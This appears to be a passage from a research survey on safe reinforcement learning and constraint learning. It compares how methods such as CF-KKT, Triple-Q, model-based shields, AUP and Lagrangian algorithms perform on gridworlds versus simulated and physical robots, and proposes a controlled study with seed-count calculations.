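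The network's accuracy at ranking states had hardly any relation to the policy's safety. On Half-Cheetah, the network separated forbidden from permitted states almost perfectly, yet the policy spent 54 steps per episode past the wall. On Hopper and the Ant task with joint speeds, the network did little better than guessing, but the policies were much safer. The Half-Cheetah policy may have crossed the wall so often because the filter removes recorded steps that end beyond the wall but keeps those that approach it at speed.

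On the benchmark's grids, too, policies matched the expert's even when the learned constraints were plainly wrong. The learned constraints also tended to be too strict in both settings. CF-KKT allowed fewer steps than the true constraint did on all five robots, and most of the constraints learned on the 7 × 7 grids were too large. These two similarities are the best evidence that anything about constraint recovery carries over from small environments, though they concern how methods fail.

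A version trained only on the counterfactual trajectories had the best average ranking accuracy, 0.78, but it allowed none of the additional recorded steps on any robot. The resulting policies committed no violations on Half-Cheetah and Walker because the robots hardly moved, and their rewards were about zero. A version trained only on the KKT loss allowed too many of the steps on four of the five robots. With both kinds of training combined, the share of steps allowed was closer to the true share than with either alone.

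The maze results predicted the best method quite well. CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in all four mazes and on all five robots. The maze results were less reliable for ranking the weaker methods. SMODICE, an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to produce a constraint, had more violations than ICSDICE in every maze, though only slightly more in one. On the robots, it had fewer violations than ICSDICE on three of the five tasks. One of these was Walker, where its 37.6 violating steps were also fewer than CF-KKT's, but its reward was much lower. As in the benchmark, the solver differed between the two settings. In the mazes, a shortest-path search on a 61 × 61 grid planned the route, and on the robots, a neural network learned the policy from recordings.

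Only one experiment, on the Half-Cheetah task of Liu and colleagues, connects these results to the earlier benchmark. In it, the KKT loss without counterfactuals led to fewer violations and higher rewards than the maximum-entropy method and the binary classifier, and did about as well as the GAIL variant. The KKT learner used only the demonstrations, although the other methods could interact with the simulator.

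CF-KKT still requires knowing the reward and, in particular, how it changes from one state to the next. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations on Half-Cheetah rose from 54 to 134 steps per episode. Training the network to match the reward's gradient as well reduced violations to 51, but this requires the true gradient, which is unavailable when the reward is inferred from human behaviour rather than written as a formula.

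## Safe-RL methods tested on grids, simulators and physical robots

In safe RL the agent doesn't have to infer the constraint, so only the policy learning has to carry over. Several researchers have each tested an idea on a grid and then on a harder task. The idea usually still worked, but only after they replaced the parts that their proofs or exact solutions depended on. Rankings of methods carry over less reliably, and a policy that is safe in a simple simulator can become unsafe when its commands are carried out by a controller that responds slowly.

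### Triple-Q with and without a table

In *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2021) present Triple-Q, an algorithm for CMDPs with a finite number of states. For every state and action it stores the expected future reward $Q(s,a)$ and the expected future utility $C(s,a)$, where utility is a quantity whose total must reach a minimum $\rho$. A cost limit fits this form if each safe step counts as one unit of utility. A third quantity, the "virtual queue" $Z$, tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the minimum. The agent takes the action that maximises

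$$Q(s,a)+\frac{Z}{\eta}\,C(s,a),$$

so $Z/\eta$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the queue:

$$Z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ Z+\rho+\epsilon-\bar U\big),$$

where $\bar U$ is the estimated average utility per episode in that batch and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin.

Wei and colleagues prove that the total violation over training is zero if the number of episodes is large enough. For a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, ten-step episodes and a policy that can exceed the minimum utility by one unit, their formula requires more than $10^{26}$ episodes. With only 100,000 episodes, the safety margin it sets would exceed 8,000 units of utility, although a ten-step episode can yield at most 10. A working agent therefore needs a far smaller margin than the theorem uses, even on a grid.

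In the grid experiment, the agent had to reach a destination quickly while hitting obstacles no more than six times per episode on average. Over five trials, Triple-Q learned a good policy that met this limit in about 20,000 episodes. It performed about as well after the researchers froze both tables and let only the queue change.

For the continuous task, Wei and colleagues used Safety Gym's point robot, which had to reach a goal with an average cost of at most 15. They could not use the tabular algorithm because its learning rate and exploration bonus depend on how often the agent has visited each state, and in a continuous space the agent almost never visits the same state twice. Their neural version, Deep Triple-Q, keeps the two value functions and the slowly changing queue, which it updates every three episodes. It also adds a policy network and a store of past experience.

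Deep Triple-Q learned a safe policy with a high reward in about 0.45 million steps, compared with 4.5 million for WCSAC, a safe variant of soft actor-critic. This result favors the queue design, but WCSAC was not included in the grid test, so the two experiments cannot show whether a ranking of methods on the grid would hold on the robot. The robot also has only two controls.

The guarantee also covers only the total over all training episodes, so very safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. This weakness matters outside the grid.

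### Oscillation around the limit

Multiplier methods tend to alternate between safe and unsafe policies during training. The multiplier peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost rises again.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, propose a method without a multiplier. Their agent has no task reward. It has to spread its visits over states and actions as evenly as possible, which means maximising the entropy $\mathcal H$ of those visits, while a constraint function $\mathcal R$ stays at or below zero. The method minimises

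$$-\mathcal H+\beta\,\max(0,\mathcal R)^2$$

with a fixed weight $\beta$. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the square of the excess. If exceeding the limit by a small amount $x$ would gain $\nu x$ of entropy, the best policy exceeds it by $\nu/(2\beta)$. At $\nu=2$, that is 0.1 for $\beta=10$ and 0.01 for $\beta=100$.

A penalty that is too large mainly slows training here, so the usual objection to fixed penalties, that nobody knows the right size in advance, matters less. On the FrozenLake grid, raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 100 increased the training needed from about 2,200 epochs to 10,000, but hardly changed the entropy once the policy met the limit. Entropy was also insensitive to $\beta$ on SafeCartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a stretch of track. Between $\beta=10$ and $\beta=200$, average entropy stayed between 787 and 826, with standard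 deviations above 200.

Wolf and colleagues compared against a primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy and a Lagrange multiplier together and whose guarantees cover only averages over training. They tuned this method before the comparison. They then counted how many saved policies kept the constraint violation within a tolerance, using policies from the last 1,000 training epochs on the grid and the last 500 on the cart.

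| Task | Seeds | Tolerance | Penalty method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 10 | 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| FrozenLake | 10 | 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| SafeCartpole | 5 | 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| SafeCartpole | 5 | 0.01 | 94% | 53% |

This is the clearest case of a ranking that carried over, since both settings used the same two methods and the same measure. The delay in the multiplier is a plausible cause, since it does not depend on whether states are discrete. On both the grid and the cart, a user who stopped training the primal-dual method at a random late epoch would have had a roughly even chance of getting a policy within the tighter tolerance.

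Wolf and colleagues had to change one part of the algorithm for continuous tasks. On the grid, it estimates how often the policy visits each state-action pair by counting. On continuous tasks, it fits a statistical model of the visits instead, and the convergence proof does not cover this case. SafeCartpole is also a small system, so it tests the move to continuous states and actions but hardly tests high-dimensional control.

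### When the shield and the policy disagree

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Classical shields have strong guarantees but need a known model of every safety-relevant transition. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a learned model instead. Before each step, the shield simulates possible futures with a neural network and estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe for the next $n$ steps. If that probability is too low, a separate safe policy takes over.

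They had already proved guarantees for this method on finite tables, and they extend the same bound to continuous states. With probability $1-\delta$, the shield's estimate is accurate to within $\epsilon$ if it simulates at least

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures and the KL divergence between real and learned transitions is at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this means 738 simulated futures, however many state variables there are.

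The condition on the model is hard to meet. For a 20-step lookahead, the KL divergence may not exceed 0.0000125. If the next state were a single number with Gaussian noise, the model's prediction could be off by at most 0.5% of the noise's standard deviation. With a small table of states, enough visits to each state can establish such accuracy. No comparable check exists for a neural network that predicts a robot's future from camera images. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) likewise requires formal guarantees of a learned model's accuracy for provable safety.

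According to *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024), an earlier shield for known continuous dynamics became intractable beyond a single time step. The paper presents its own method as the first with guarantees over an unlimited horizon for continuous systems with unknown dynamics.

When Goodall and Belardinelli applied their shield to Safety Gym without changes, the returns varied widely. They suspect that the shield and the policy conflicted. The policy would choose the direct route to the goal, which crosses a hazard, the shield would brake, and the policy would choose the same route again, so the robot never got round the hazard. They did not test this explanation separately, but it suggests why an exact solver on a grid might never reveal the problem. If the solver treats the shield's interventions as part of the environment, a blocked move acts like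 a wall and the best policy goes around it. A grid agent that learned its route as if there were no shield could get stuck in the same way as the robot.

The remedy, which has three versions, is to give the policy some information about safety. The simplest version adds a critic that predicts future penalties. The other two change the policy gradient directly, one with probabilistic logic and the other with an idea from counterexamples in program verification. The baseline learns the same kind of world model but uses a Lagrangian method instead of a shield. The table lists the return at the end of training, then the total violations during training.

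| Task and training frames | Penalty critic | Probabilistic logic | Counterexamples | Lagrangian baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals, 1 million | 17.3 / 9,354 | 17.8 / 13,937 | 18.2 / 10,766 | 19.2 / 24,996 |
| Point, goals with more hazards, 1.5 million | 10.6 / 29,720 | 10.3 / 30,673 | 9.2 / 30,839 | 15.8 / 52,157 |
| Car, goals, 1 million | 8.9 / 11,423 | 5.9 / 13,236 | 6.0 / 14,500 | 11.2 / 28,639 |
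| Point, goals, 10 million | 16.6 / 19,039 | 19.5 / 17,049 | 18.7 / 18,320 | 19.7 / 46,153 |

The shielded agents committed 41% to 63% fewer violations than the baseline but usually earned a lower return. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the simple critic diverges in long runs, though its average return fell only from 17.3 to 16.6, well within one standard deviation. The shielded agents still committed thousands of violations. The shield learns its model from the same training run, so it offers little protection at the start, when the agent needs it most.

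### Side effects, from small grids to SafeLife

Ray and colleagues point out that only one environment in AI Safety Gridworlds, the suite by Leike and colleagues, is designated for safe exploration. Most of the others concern different ways an agent can do the wrong thing. The agent sees one reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it also behaves as the designer wanted. In the side-effects environment, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved again, and the visible reward does not penalize this.

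This kind of mistake does not depend on the size of the environment. If the reward does not account for the box, the best policy will not either, whether the agent moves on a grid or controls a robot arm. However, a remedy may be harder to scale up because it requires measuring how much the agent has changed its surroundings.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures this by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The agent maximises

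$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big| ,$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $Q_i$ is the best total reward attainable for the $i$-th of $k$ auxiliary goals, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer can generate the auxiliary goals at random. Suppose that pushing the box into the corner saves 3 points but lowers the attainable value of an auxiliary goal from 8 to 0. With one auxiliary goal and $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty is 4, so the agent takes the longer route and keeps the box movable.

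This worked on small grids, where an agent can often solve for each $Q_i$ with a table. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that research on side effects had generally been limited to such grids. Side effects are much harder to avoid in SafeLife, a larger environment. Its cells live or die according to the number of living neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life, and nothing can appear or die in the eight cells around the agent. The agent can therefore disrupt a moving pattern by walking up to it, and the damage may spread long after the agent has left. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contrasts this with AI Safety Gridworlds, which has a few fixed levels, each with one side effect that appears immediately. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced SafeLife, said that AUP needed further research before it could work in large,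 changing environments.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. The penalty carried over, but the agent had to learn the auxiliary values instead of computing them from a table. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough, which surprised Turner and colleagues.

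SafeLife is still a grid with discrete moves, so the result concerns size and complicated dynamics, not continuous control. AUP's comparison with doing nothing would need rethinking on a robot. A SafeLife agent can stand still harmlessly, but a legged robot that applies no torque collapses, and a quadrotor that switches off its motors falls. With that baseline, AUP would penalise the robot for staying upright or in the air.

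### Rankings in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray and colleagues used Safety Gym to compare two multiplier methods with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. CPO has a theoretical guarantee that each update will nearly satisfy the constraint, which the standard multiplier methods lack. CPO had also done better in the study that introduced it.

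The table gives each method's return, followed by its cost above the limit of 25, both as a share of unconstrained PPO's. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO. Each result averages three seeds per task.

| Method | All 18 tasks | Point | Car | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.57 / 0.01 | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
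| CPO | 0.78 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 1.07 |

The multiplier methods stayed close to the limit on every robot, but CPO did not. Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the original CPO study, and they attribute it to approximation errors in tasks they believe are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original study had used. The earlier tests included simulated robots, so the finding reversed between continuous-control tasks. Results from a small simulator can therefore fail to carry over to a larger one, as results from a grid can.

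Unconstrained methods learned to make the quadruped walk, and constrained methods learned to avoid hazards when walking was not required. When the quadruped had to do both, the multiplier methods earned almost no reward, even with ten times as much training as the point and car robots received. An ordinary gridworld could not reveal this problem because its agent can already move on its first attempt, so a penalty for hazards cannot stop it from learning how. A robot penalised while it is still learning to walk may learn to stand still instead.

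Results on the successor suite, Safety-Gymnasium, show how much the ranking depends on the task. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained methods for single robots on six tasks that limit a robot's speed and twenty that require navigation, mostly among randomly placed objects. PID-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier using the current violation and its trend as well as accumulated past violations. PCPO is a variant of CPO that first improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the limit. The results below show how often the average cost stayed within the limit for five of the methods.

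| Method | Speed tasks within limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within limit (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 14 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 8 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 6 | 9 |
| CPO | 6 | 8 |
| PCPO | 6 | 9 |

CPO met the limit slightly more often than PPO-Lagrangian on the speed tasks, but PPO-Lagrangian met it most often of all eight methods on the navigation tasks. On three of the four quadruped tasks, however, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit while earning less than 10% of PPO's reward, so those successes mean little.

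The number of motors does not explain which tasks are hard. Seven of the eight methods met the speed limit on a humanoid with 17 motors, but only one met the limit when the two-motor point robot had to press buttons among hazards and moving obstacles. Ji and colleagues link unstable performance to the randomness of the navigation tasks. They also found that PPO-Lagrangian swings around the limit more than CPO during training, and that the PID version swings less. This agrees with the FrozenLake result and suggests that grid results are more useful for predicting how a method will fail than which method will perform best.

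Two implementations of the same method can differ as much as two different methods. In the same comparison, PPO-Lagrangian got 72% of PPO's reward on the humanoid with one code library and 7% with another. Grid tests and robot tests normally use separate code, so a change in how methods rank between them may come from the code rather than the environments.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, varied the robot more systematically, from a swimmer with two motors to a walker with ten. They set the cost limit to zero and gave every method the same underlying learner, TRPO. They found no clear overall trend in reward or cost as the robots became more complex. The type of robot mattered more than its complexity. Multiplier methods were the safest on legged robots but learned little on robot arms, where methods with a separate safety layer did well.

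One version of the safety layer predicts the next step's cost with a model that is linear in the action, then changes the action as little as possible to keep the predicted cost under the limit. This worked well on a drone and a three-joint arm, whose costs are close enough to linear over a single step. On Ant, which has eight motors and legs that repeatedly hit the ground, the linear approximation failed and costs rose sharply. Tests on the simple robots alone would have given a false impression of the method. In their overview, Zhao and colleagues say that safety layers reduce cost better than the other methods, but in their comparison by category they rank these layers last for safety.

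### From a simulator to a physical robot

Even a complete set of simulated robots doesn't test everything that matters on physical ones. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may have limited relevance to complex real applications, and name transfer to physical robots as future work. Safety during training also matters more on physical robots. Ray and colleagues note that agents trained with standard methods that keep no record of past experience must keep having unsafe encounters to learn from them. The best shielded agent in the first row of the shielding table had 9,354 violations, which are harmless in a simulator but might destroy a physical robot.

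Researchers therefore usually train in simulation, often with a simplified model of the robot. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) study how much safety is lost when a policy trained on a simplified model moves to the full system without further training, in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. Their example is a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. The simplified model has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, and assumes that the quadrotor reaches any commanded pitch angle instantly. The full model adds the pitch angle and its rate of change, and a low-level controller has to turn the aircraft towards the commanded angle.

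If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, they prove that it stays safe in the full model with a probability of at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the tracking error that remains after each step, $e_0$ is the initial error, $\beta$ is the error added per unit of change in the command, and $D$ bounds the total change in the commands over the flight. $L$ measures how strongly an error in pitch affects the aircraft's motion. Suppose $\delta=0.025$ and $L(e_0+\beta D)=0.02$. If the controller halves its error at every step ($\alpha=0.5$), the bound is 93.5%. If it removes only a tenth of the error at every step ($\alpha=0.9$), the bound is 77.5%. $D$ tends to grow with the length of the flight, so the bound may fall to zero on a long flight.

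Rabiei and colleagues trained a PPO-Lagrangian policy on the simplified model. The goal lay on the edge of the forbidden region, so even a small overshoot would count as a violation. They then flew the policy in a simulation of the full model, from 100 starting conditions for each controller setting. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of at most 0.6). These settings also produced the largest tracking errors. For each of the other settings, zero violations in 100 flights is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

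The experiment supports the theorem qualitatively more than quantitatively. The theorem requires at most 0.025 expected unsafe steps over a whole episode. During training, the researchers applied that limit to the discounted cost averaged over the steps, which would allow about five unsafe steps in a 200-step episode. The policy did better than its training limit required, for reasons the proof does not cover.

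Gridworlds and many simulated robots assume that an agent's actions take effect without a separate controller to carry them out. When a gridworld agent chooses to move right, it moves right, or slips with a fixed probability. In the standard MuJoCo tasks, the simulator applies the chosen motor command directly. In the quadrotor study, however, a controller carried out the policy's commands, and the same policy was safe or unsafe depending on which controller was used. Simulated continuous control is thus a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm still works with neural networks and real-valued actions, but a claim that a physical robot will be safe also needs evidence about its controller, sensors and surroundings. The quadrotor tests were also simulations, with exact measurements and no wind, so they isolate the effect of the controller but don't test the effects of sensors or surroundings.

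## What study would settle the question

Existing comparisons between grids and robots change the policy solver, the dynamics and often the constraint at the same time, so they can't show which change caused a difference in the results. A better study would vary these factors separately. Research on reinforcement learning without safety constraints offers guidance on how to do this and shows how easily such comparisons go wrong.

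### Do small environments predict large ones?

According to *Can we hop in general?* (2024), reinforcement-learning researchers rarely discuss whether their benchmarks represent the problems they care about. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) did examine this in *MDP Playground*. They built toy problems in which a researcher can vary one property, such as the delay before a reward arrives, the number of irrelevant variables, or how long each action lasts, and hold the rest fixed. The discrete problems in their experiments have eight states and eight actions, and the continuous ones involve moving a rigid body to a target. They also wrote software that adds some of these properties to Atari games and MuJoCo robots, so they could look for the same trends there as in the toy problems.

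The effect of the time unit carried over most clearly. In the toy problem, performance peaked at an intermediate value. Tuning the time unit on MuJoCo robots improved performance by as much as 100% over the default in some cases. The choice mattered more on Half-Cheetah than on the toy problem. In another experiment, adding irrelevant variables to the toy problem made agents perform worse, even though the number of relevant variables stayed at two.

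A full training run on a discrete toy problem took about 35 seconds on one laptop core. But Rajan and colleagues warn that toy problems yield only high-level insights. Such problems can show that a setting matters, but not which value to use on a robot, and they leave out interactions between a robot's joints.

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, asked whether small experiments would have led to the same conclusions as a famous large one. Rainbow is an agent that adds six improvements to DQN, a method that learns the value of each action with a neural network. The original evidence came from 57 Atari games and took about 34,200 GPU hours. Obando-Ceron and Castro added each improvement to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, on four classic control tasks with 100 runs each and on five miniature Atari games, played on 10 × 10 grids, with 10 runs each.

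Combining all six improvements was again the best overall choice, but the effects of single improvements were less consistent. Predicting the whole distribution of future rewards, instead of only the average, had helped on Atari but sometimes hurt on the small tasks. Obando-Ceron and Castro concede that it is much easier to revisit a result than to discover it.

One finding from the small tasks was then tested on larger ones. On the small tasks, DQN learned much better with a mean-squared-error loss than with its usual loss. On 60 Atari games, the mean-squared-error loss with a newer optimiser clearly beat the usual loss with the older optimiser. But when both losses used the older optimiser, the usual one tended to do better, so the finding carried over only when the optimiser was changed too. None of these tasks had continuous actions or safety constraints.

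A study of transfer should use the same kind of observation throughout, because the way an agent observes its environment can also distort a comparison. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tried to predict DQN's performance from difficulty measures designed for tabular RL, such as the number of steps between distant states. One linear model for all their tasks explained 9% of the variation. Separate models explained 60% when the agent received a list of state variables and 30% when it received images.

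*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on rankings. It compares methods for training policies from fixed datasets, again without safety constraints. Conservative Q-learning, which deliberately keeps its value estimates low, came last of ten methods in continuous control but third of five on Atari. Rankings were also unstable within continuous control. In about 20% to 25% of random subsets of 10 to 15 datasets, the top method differed from the top method on the full set of 57.

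Omi and colleagues also grouped the datasets by the source of the demonstrations, such as people, scripts or trained agents. The average correlation between the groups' rankings was about 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A study comparing grids with robots would therefore need a similar baseline to interpret a low correlation, and it should use demonstrations from the same kind of expert in every environment.

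Results seem easier to predict when the environment stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used small training runs in two games to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation.

### The statistical objection

Even a well-designed comparison can fail because results vary so much between random seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on Half-Cheetah that differed only in random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups looked like results from two different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

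Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how often a typical experiment would mislead. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks, treated the results as the truth, and compared small samples of the runs against them. With equal weight on every task, the usual bootstrap confidence intervals became reliable only at around 100 seeds. Under a stricter weighting, which prevents an algorithm from winning only because the weights favour it, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more. They conclude that researchers should rely less on rankings and do more controlled experiments on how algorithms work.

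Faster simulators partly address the objection that such a study would take too much computation. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in their safe-RL benchmark with 20 seeds. The margin of error fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20. On two tasks, the margin was smaller with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to score similarly. Graphics processors make dozens of seeds practical, but probably not thousands for every method and task.

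Running more seeds also cannot make up for poor tuning. Omi and colleagues found that results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of method-dataset combinations. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one PPO setting on a box-pushing task, the rewards of three methods rose from 25–34 to about 81, overtaking a method that had previously scored higher. Every method in a comparison therefore needs the same tuning budget.

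### The tasks

The proposed study is closer to the controlled experiments that Jordan and colleagues recommend than to a leaderboard. It varies four factors at two levels each, and each of the 16 combinations is a task.

| Factor | Simple level | Harder level |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state variables | 4 | 100 |
| Momentum | agent chooses any velocity at each step | velocity changes by at most one cell per step along each axis |
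| Constraint | a strip along one edge of the map | four separate obstacles |
| Policy solver | exact | PPO-Lagrangian |

All 16 tasks use a map of 20 × 20 cells with nine possible speeds along each axis, which gives 32,400 states. The four basic variables are the agent's position and latest velocity along each axis. The agents with and without momentum can reach the same speeds, but only the one without momentum can stop or turn back at once. The strip is three cells wide and each obstacle is a 4 × 4 block, so both constraints forbid about 15% of the map. The rewards should lead an agent that ignores the constraint into the forbidden area.

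The study can use an exact solver with 100 variables if 96 of them are random numbers, drawn afresh at every step, that no action can influence. The classifier receives all 100 variables and must learn which ones matter. The solver averages the learned cost of each of the 32,400 underlying states over the random numbers and then solves the resulting small table. The solution is still optimal, provided that the cost depends only on the state and adds up over time.

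Random numbers can mislead a classifier, but they don't reproduce the difficulty of coordinating many joints. The study therefore needs two more sets of tasks. One repeats the eight PPO-Lagrangian tasks with real-valued positions, speeds and accelerations. The other uses Half-Cheetah and Ant, each once with a wall and once with a more complicated constraint. That constraint could be a set of obstacles for Ant and, for Half-Cheetah, which moves along a line, patches of ground that its feet must not touch, as in one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks. This makes 28 tasks in total.

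Seven existing methods could run on every task: the binary classifier, the GAIL variant, the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, the variational method, and three separate methods from Baert, Subramanian and Hugessen and their respective colleagues. All demonstrations come from a PPO-Lagrangian agent that knows the constraint, and the researchers discard any run that breaks it. They try 25 settings of each method per task and choose the one that best matches held-out demonstrations, because a real user would not have the true constraint to check against.

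### Measurements and controls

The study should measure four things for every method:

- **Violation rate:** counted per test trajectory, not per time step.
- **Reward:** the average reward before the first violation.
- **Constraint recovery:** the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, calculated as in Zhang and colleagues' mazes. With momentum, the researchers also compare the learned region with the backward reachable tube.
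- **Transfer:** the violation rate of a new agent that trains under the finished constraint but moves differently. For example, it might brake half as hard or lose its diagonal moves.

One control agent receives the true constraint and uses the same policy solver as the methods being tested. If this agent also breaks the constraint, the solver is at least partly responsible. Liu and colleagues included such an agent in their benchmark, but some constraint-learning methods outperformed it on the easier tasks, so its performance is a reference point rather than an upper limit.

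A second check is to freeze each learned constraint and train a fresh policy under it. Suppose a method breaks the true constraint in 40% of runs, the fresh policy in 15% and the control in 10%. Then about 10 percentage points of the method's violation rate come from policy learning, 5 from errors in the constraint, and 25 from training a policy while the constraint keeps changing. The split is approximate because an overly strict constraint can hide a weak policy.

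For safe RL, researchers could compare several methods in the control's role, such as PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CRPO.

### How many seeds

The number of seeds per method needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ between two methods is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If violation rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the difference to detect is also 0.2, $n$ is 15.7, so each method needs about 16 seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same figure for language-model training when the difference equals one standard deviation. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

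Under the same assumptions, a comparison with five seeds, the number Liu and colleagues used for each MuJoCo task, would detect a difference of 0.2 only about 29% of the time. For 80% power, the difference would have to be about 0.4, or about 0.6 with the three seeds used for the driving tasks. Liu and colleagues' significance tests each compare repeated runs of policies from a single training seed, and they average the p-values. This indicates whether two trained policies differ, but not whether the methods would differ again after retraining.

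The standard deviation of 0.2 is a guess. If a method learned a perfectly safe policy with half the seeds and an always unsafe one with the rest, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and the study would need about 98 seeds per method. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends estimating the standard deviation from a pilot study with at least 20 seeds. In one of its examples, an unlucky pilot with 5 seeds leads researchers to choose 7 seeds when they need 17. The paper also recommends using more seeds than the formula gives, and Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different standard deviations.

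Seven methods form 21 pairs, so some differences would look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 21, which raises the number of seeds needed to about 31. The study could reasonably use 32 seeds per method and task. Each seed would have new demonstrations and, except in the robot tasks, a new map. All methods would use the same demonstrations and map for a given seed.

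The design is much more sensitive to the four factors than to differences between methods on one task. To measure how momentum affects a method, for example, researchers can compare the 256 runs on the eight tasks with momentum to the 256 runs on the eight tasks without it. If the standard deviation is 0.2, this comparison can detect a change of about 0.05 in the violation rate. The design can also detect whether one factor changes the effect of another by about 0.1, such as whether momentum matters more with PPO-Lagrangian than with an exact solver.

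Eight of the tasks take little compute because exact solvers can handle them. For the other 20, seven methods and the control would need 5,120 final runs and 4,000 tuning runs. Liu and colleagues report 2 to 4 hours per run for MuJoCo, so these runs would take about five to eleven weeks on 20 machines. Retraining agents for the frozen constraints and the new dynamics could double that time.

### Criteria fixed in advance

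The researchers should publish their criteria for success before the first run, so that they cannot choose favourable ones afterwards. "Ordinary grids" are the two tasks with an exact solver, four variables and no momentum. "Large tasks" are the four real-valued tasks with 100 variables and the four robot tasks.

The researchers rank the methods on each task by reward before the first violation, and count methods as tied if the data do not show which is better. They compare the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of methods in the same order on both tasks minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With seven methods and four reversed pairs, the correlation is $(17-4)/21 \approx 0.62$. Two random rankings would agree at least this well 3.5% of the time.

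| Claim | Supports carry-over | Refutes it | Confines it to some methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm still runs | all seven methods train successfully with at least 30 of 32 seeds on every large task | none does | some do |
| The ranking holds | average correlation between ordinary grids and large tasks is at least 0.62, and at most 0.1 below the average between large tasks | it is below 0.2, although large tasks agree with each other at 0.62 or more | some methods never move more than one place, but others do |
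| The policy stays safe | every method that is safe on ordinary grids is safe on large tasks | none is | some are |
| The constraint is right | every method with an overlap of at least 0.7 on ordinary grids loses at most 0.1 on large tasks and stays safe under new dynamics | none does | some do |

Training succeeds if the run produces no undefined values and the policy earns more reward than an untrained one. A method counts as safe if its violation rate is at most 0.1 above the control's and it earns at least 80% of the control's reward. The reward threshold rules out a robot that avoids violations by standing still. Both thresholds are partly arbitrary, and a user with a dangerous robot would want stricter ones.

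To show that safety or constraint recovery carries over, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference should lie within the permitted margin. A statistically nonsignificant difference is not enough, since a small study could miss a large difference. If the interval lies entirely outside the margin, the method fails, and if it crosses the margin, the result is undecided. The ranking result is also undecided if the large tasks give conflicting results. If no method reaches an overlap of 0.7 on the ordinary grids, which is quite possible given the results on the benchmark's 7 × 7 maps, there is no successful recovery to carry over.

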